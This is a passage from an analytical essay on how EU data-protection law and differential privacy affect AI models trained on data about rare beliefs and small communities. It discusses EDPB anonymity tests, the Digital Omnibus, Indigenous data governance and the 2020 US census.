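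These rules protect people with unusual beliefs, but they also give developers a reason to leave those beliefs out. The easiest way to comply is to filter out any text that links a person to a religion. The filter would keep much of the text about a large church, because catechisms, encyclopedias and news reports describe its teaching without discussing any private individual, but it would remove everything about the congregation's rule, because the only text about that rule is personal. The Board leaves some room to avoid this by accepting that a developer may need personal data to prevent bias and errors, provided that this purpose is specific and that synthetic or anonymous data would not achieve it.

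### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to show that their finished models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board says that not all models are anonymous, because training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators must decide case by case whether anyone could extract personal data from a model.

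A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining a person's data from it is insignificant for everyone whose data the developer used. This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model, including by statistical inference, and to obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what else an attacker may know. They may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

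The legal test for anonymity depends on what people could obtain from a model, not on how many bits it stores. A model that has memorized some data could therefore still be legally anonymous if no realistic attack can recover that data.

Label memorization without extraction is a harder case. A model that can output only "yes" or "no" will never print the hospital's name, but it isn't necessarily anonymous, because the Board lists membership inference among the risks to assess. If, as before, models trained with the hernia post answer "no" 90 percent of the time and models trained without it do so 5 percent of the time, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that the developer used the post can be about 95 percent sure after seeing one "no". The attacker needs to ask only one question, and doesn't need to train a second model to estimate the 5 percent, since anyone can guess that a model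 without the post would accept a signature.

A strict regulator would therefore find that this model is not anonymous. A more lenient one could reply that the attacker must already have the post, which is public, and learns only that a company trained on it. The Board has not said how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant, or how much it matters that an inference is harmless. The finding would be much less open to dispute if the story had come from a clinic's files instead of a public post.

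Under the strict reading, accuracy and anonymity conflict. When one person is the only source of a rule, anyone who sees that a model has learned the rule can tell that it learned from her. With differential privacy (DP) for each person at ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50 percent confident that her data was used could become at most 73 percent confident, but the model would rarely give the community's answer. Training on a published account avoids the conflict, because detecting that the developer used it exposes nobody.

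Average leakage rates are also weak evidence under the Board's wording, because both likelihoods must be insignificant for any data subject. The Board lists the uniqueness of training records among the characteristics that affect identification, and warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It calls on regulators to check whether a developer used effective techniques such as DP, but doesn't specify a value of ε or a privacy unit.

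A model that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal ground for running it as well as for training it, and has to respect people's rights over their data. If a model passes and its developer can show that operating it involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to operating it, even if the developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. Regulators can still act against the unlawful training. A developer who can't document a claim of anonymity may be in breach for that reason alone.

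### Does a model contain personal data?

Regulators have disagreed about this. In July 2024, five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only relations between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but cannot demand changes to the model.

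Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the parameters of OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that the models could reproduce. OpenAI had argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the dataset as a whole. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings, and because they concerned copyright, neither decides what counts as personal data. The facts also differed, since simple prompts could retrieve the lyrics in the Munich case.

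In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues against treating models as stores of personal data. The paper is an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, written as policy advocacy to warn against overregulation. Stout argues that parameters encode probabilities rather than records, that word-for-word memorization is rare, and that the law should step in when a model's output discloses personal data. Text that recurs often or follows a template is most likely to leak, while one-off facts about private individuals rarely leak.

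Much of this agrees with the extraction experiments, but Stout's figures are less reassuring than they look. Stout cites researchers who confirmed only 604 memorized passages in more than 600,000 GPT-2 outputs, or about 0.1 percent, but they checked just 1,800 outputs by hand, so 604 is a minimum. Borkar and colleagues also extracted email addresses that each appeared only once in the training text. More importantly, Stout deliberately defines memorization as reproduction of text, which excludes the yes-or-no model. Stout acknowledges that reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk, and that a paraphrase can also disclose information.

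Stout and the Board both care about what someone can get out of a model, but they differ over when the law should apply and who has to prove what. Stout would wait for a harmful output, while the Board expects the developer to show in advance that one is very unlikely. The practical difference may be small for common opinions, but waiting is riskier for a person who is the only source of a view, because nobody may be testing for her case and one disclosure is enough to harm her. California's legislature has taken a position between the two. Since 2025, the state's privacy law has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

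### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The part that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the proposed amendments to the GDPR are not yet law. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) cautions that any line of the amendments could change before the two sides agree.

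The Council's text would add an article confirming that developers may rely on "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to process personal data when they build or run AI. Many already do, but the legal position is disputed. *AI*, a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the change a massive loophole and a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also describes it as a loss for data protection. Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, defended the package in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). She said it simplifies the rules while keeping high standards of privacy.

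This article would settle less about rare beliefs than either side implies. Legitimate interest is a ground for processing data under Article 6 of the GDPR, but sensitive data also need an exception under Article 9. The Commission's original proposal included one for AI development. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to stop the model from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. That would protect the woman's brother, but applied to her religion, it could also produce a model that has memorized the rule about elders and is not allowed to mention it.

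Another dispute concerns the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted information to count as personal only for organizations that could reasonably identify the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to a developer who had no way of knowing whose hernia the post described, even though the brother's neighbors could name him. The Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

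### One member's choice, everyone's representation

The GDPR gives rights to individuals, not to groups. The woman can object to the use of her posts or ask a developer to erase them, and if she succeeds, the model may lose its only source on the rule. The other 299 members have no right to keep the posts in or to be told of their removal. If she leaves her posts in and the other members object, they have a right to remove only the passages about themselves.

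Her brother also has a claim, and he could ask the developer to erase the story of his operation even though she wants doctors to read it. Deleting the whole post would satisfy him but also remove the rule. Removing the mentions of him, the hospital and the month but keeping the part about the elders would respect both their wishes. Someone who understands the post would have to make those edits, because automated removal tools generally look for names and numbers.

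Consent has the same limits, because the agreement of the member who posted can also affect the member who never did. Information about the congregation in general isn't that member's personal data until someone, such as the hospital manager, applies it to them. The GDPR may then restrict what the manager does, though not what the model has already learned. A right to bring complaints through a representative organization doesn't fill this gap, because the organization still enforces individuals' rights.

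When the only source of a view asks for her data to be deleted, the developer should therefore also repeat its privacy tests, since removing one person's data can expose another's. With her permission, it should tell the congregation that its rule will disappear from the model and offer to use a published account instead. The developer must not wait for a reply before deleting her data, because that would let the community's wish to be represented override her right to leave.

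### Community control and the CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed the best-known rules for data that belong to a community as well as to individuals. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under these principles, data about a people should benefit that people, and the people should decide how others use it. Those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the people's self-determination, and should judge harms and benefits by that people's values as well as their own.

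The principles respond to the open data movement, which asks that data be easy to find, obtain and reuse. Open data most benefits those with the most computing power. For example, a community can publish records of its language or customs for its own children, and a company can then use them to build a product and sell it back to the community.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how community control can work. In 2018, it asked speakers of te reo Māori to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It describes itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Its license, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, allows only uses that benefit Māori. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies.

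This addresses the problem of one member deciding for everyone, because an institution the speakers trust decides instead. It also shows that a minority can contribute enough data for a useful model without giving the data away. But Te Hiku controls only its own archive. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on audio from the web, including Māori speech, without needing Te Hiku's recordings.

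The congregation could copy the arrangement, but its claim would be weaker. Indigenous peoples' authority over their data rests on their right as peoples to govern themselves, which a religious association of 300 doesn't have. Collective authority can also silence dissenters, such as members who would rather sign the form. A fair arrangement would let the community decide on texts written in its name while leaving members free to speak for themselves.

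### The 2020 US census

Many of these questions have already come up in the US census. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but tribal governments, towns and federal agencies need accurate counts of small populations. In earlier censuses, the Bureau protected people partly by swapping some households' records between areas. The Bureau explains in a brief that swapping records and suppressing data were not designed to withstand newer attacks that rebuild individual records from published tables. When it simulated such an attack on the 2010 tables, it rebuilt records, matched them to commercial data and correctly identified about one person in six.

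For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, adding random noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the city block. It then adjusted the results so that they were whole numbers, never negative, and added up. Only the states' total populations stayed exact, whereas in 2010 the population of every block had been exact.

The adjustment caused a problem that noise alone would not have. Noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but a count can't go below zero, so on average the smallest counts rise. Because the totals are fixed, larger counts have to fall. A people concentrated on a reservation can therefore be undercounted there and overcounted in surrounding areas where almost none of them live. The economist Randall Akee found this kind of pattern in trial data that the Bureau produced in 2019 by applying its new method to the 2010 census. The National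 Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) reports Akee's conclusion that the method systematically worsened an existing undercount of about 5 percent on reservations.

Tribal organizations objected early and repeatedly. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI, 2021) wrote to the Census Bureau that inaccurate data would have an unacceptable impact on tribal nations. The Bureau's own National Advisory Committee wrote in *NAC Recommendations May 27, 2021 Special Meeting on Differential Privacy* (2021) that governments use the counts to allocate money, so losing even a few people on paper can significantly affect a small community. In a village of 60, for example, an error of ten people would change the count by a sixth.

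The Bureau responded by consulting tribes and changing the method. It had presented the new system to tribes in October 2019, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Tribal Consultations with Federally Recognized Tribes* (2020). It then gave tribal areas their own branch in the geographic hierarchy, so that they received privacy budget directly. It also loosened the budget for data on people from ε = 4 in the 2019 trial to 10.3 in an April 2021 trial and 17.14 in the final redistricting data. At 17.14, the formal guarantee allows a probability ratio of about 28 million. The noise on any one table can still give much stronger protection, because the Bureau divided the budget among many tables.

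Even with a larger budget, the Bureau published full tables for detailed tribal groups only above certain population thresholds, because noise would have overwhelmed the smaller counts. News4JAX's *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data* (2023), an Associated Press report, found that most tribal groups would not get the full set of demographic data they had received after the previous census. The figures the Bureau did release for small groups were also less accurate.

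The US government reversed course in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all new products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Census Bureau leaders read the ban as also covering record swapping, so they can't simply return to the methods of 2010.

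The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order as putting accuracy first, after complaints that noise had made statistics less trustworthy. It concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. The 2020 figures will not change. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish moving the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, to the new methods by 2029.

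Data users expect small populations to lose out again. The Association of Public Data Users warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that figures for tribal and rural areas may be grouped too broadly to be useful, or disappear. It adds that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. Officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that in September more than 100 organizations asked the Commerce Department to postpone the order because it had delayed the year's survey results with no new date.

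Simple arithmetic supports some of the users' case. Rounding a count to the nearest ten produces a typical error of about 2.9 people, compared with 1.4 for DP noise at ε = 1, and rounding provides no DP guarantee. But the DP error is smaller only when the agency publishes few figures. If a hundred figures share the same budget, the noise on each is far larger than the rounding error. For a group of forty people, though, merging is worse than either method because it hides the group completely, while a noisy count of 37 or 44 still shows that the group exists.

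Developers face the same choice when they decide how to protect rare views. The conflict between privacy and representing small groups remains without differential privacy, because filtering out a group's texts or treating it as part of a larger group is a form of coarsening. Language models also lack an advantage the census had, which was that tribes could see the damage because the Bureau applied its method to old data and published the results before using it on new data.

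### What developers should disclose

Developers could give small groups a similar chance to object. The EDPB already expects developers to show regulators records containing much of the information this would require, including who tested a model, how, and with what results, but the public usually sees far less.

A developer who claims that a model is private should report the privacy unit, ε and δ, and the stages of training that the guarantee covers. If the unit is smaller than a person, the developer should also report the guarantee for a typical contributor and for the most prolific one. These two guarantees can differ greatly, as they did for the Enron emails.

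Developers should report accuracy by how many people in the training data hold a view, along with results for the same model trained without differential privacy if they have one. Overall accuracy and the gap between groups are not enough without this breakdown. Developers should also report how often the model gives a made-up answer about a rare group instead of "I don't know". Testing these things requires data about people's beliefs, so developers will need volunteers who give explicit consent.

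Developers should test for leakage on the most unusual records as well as a random sample, and report how many records they tested. They should also publish how they handle deletion requests from someone who may be the only source of a view.

Some of these disclosures could expose people. A table row for the congregation would confirm that its members' writing was in the training data, and a row for a community of twelve would expose its members even more. Public results should therefore combine many unrelated groups into bands based on how many contributors hold a view, such as one, two to ten, or eleven to a hundred. Each community could receive its own result privately if it asked.
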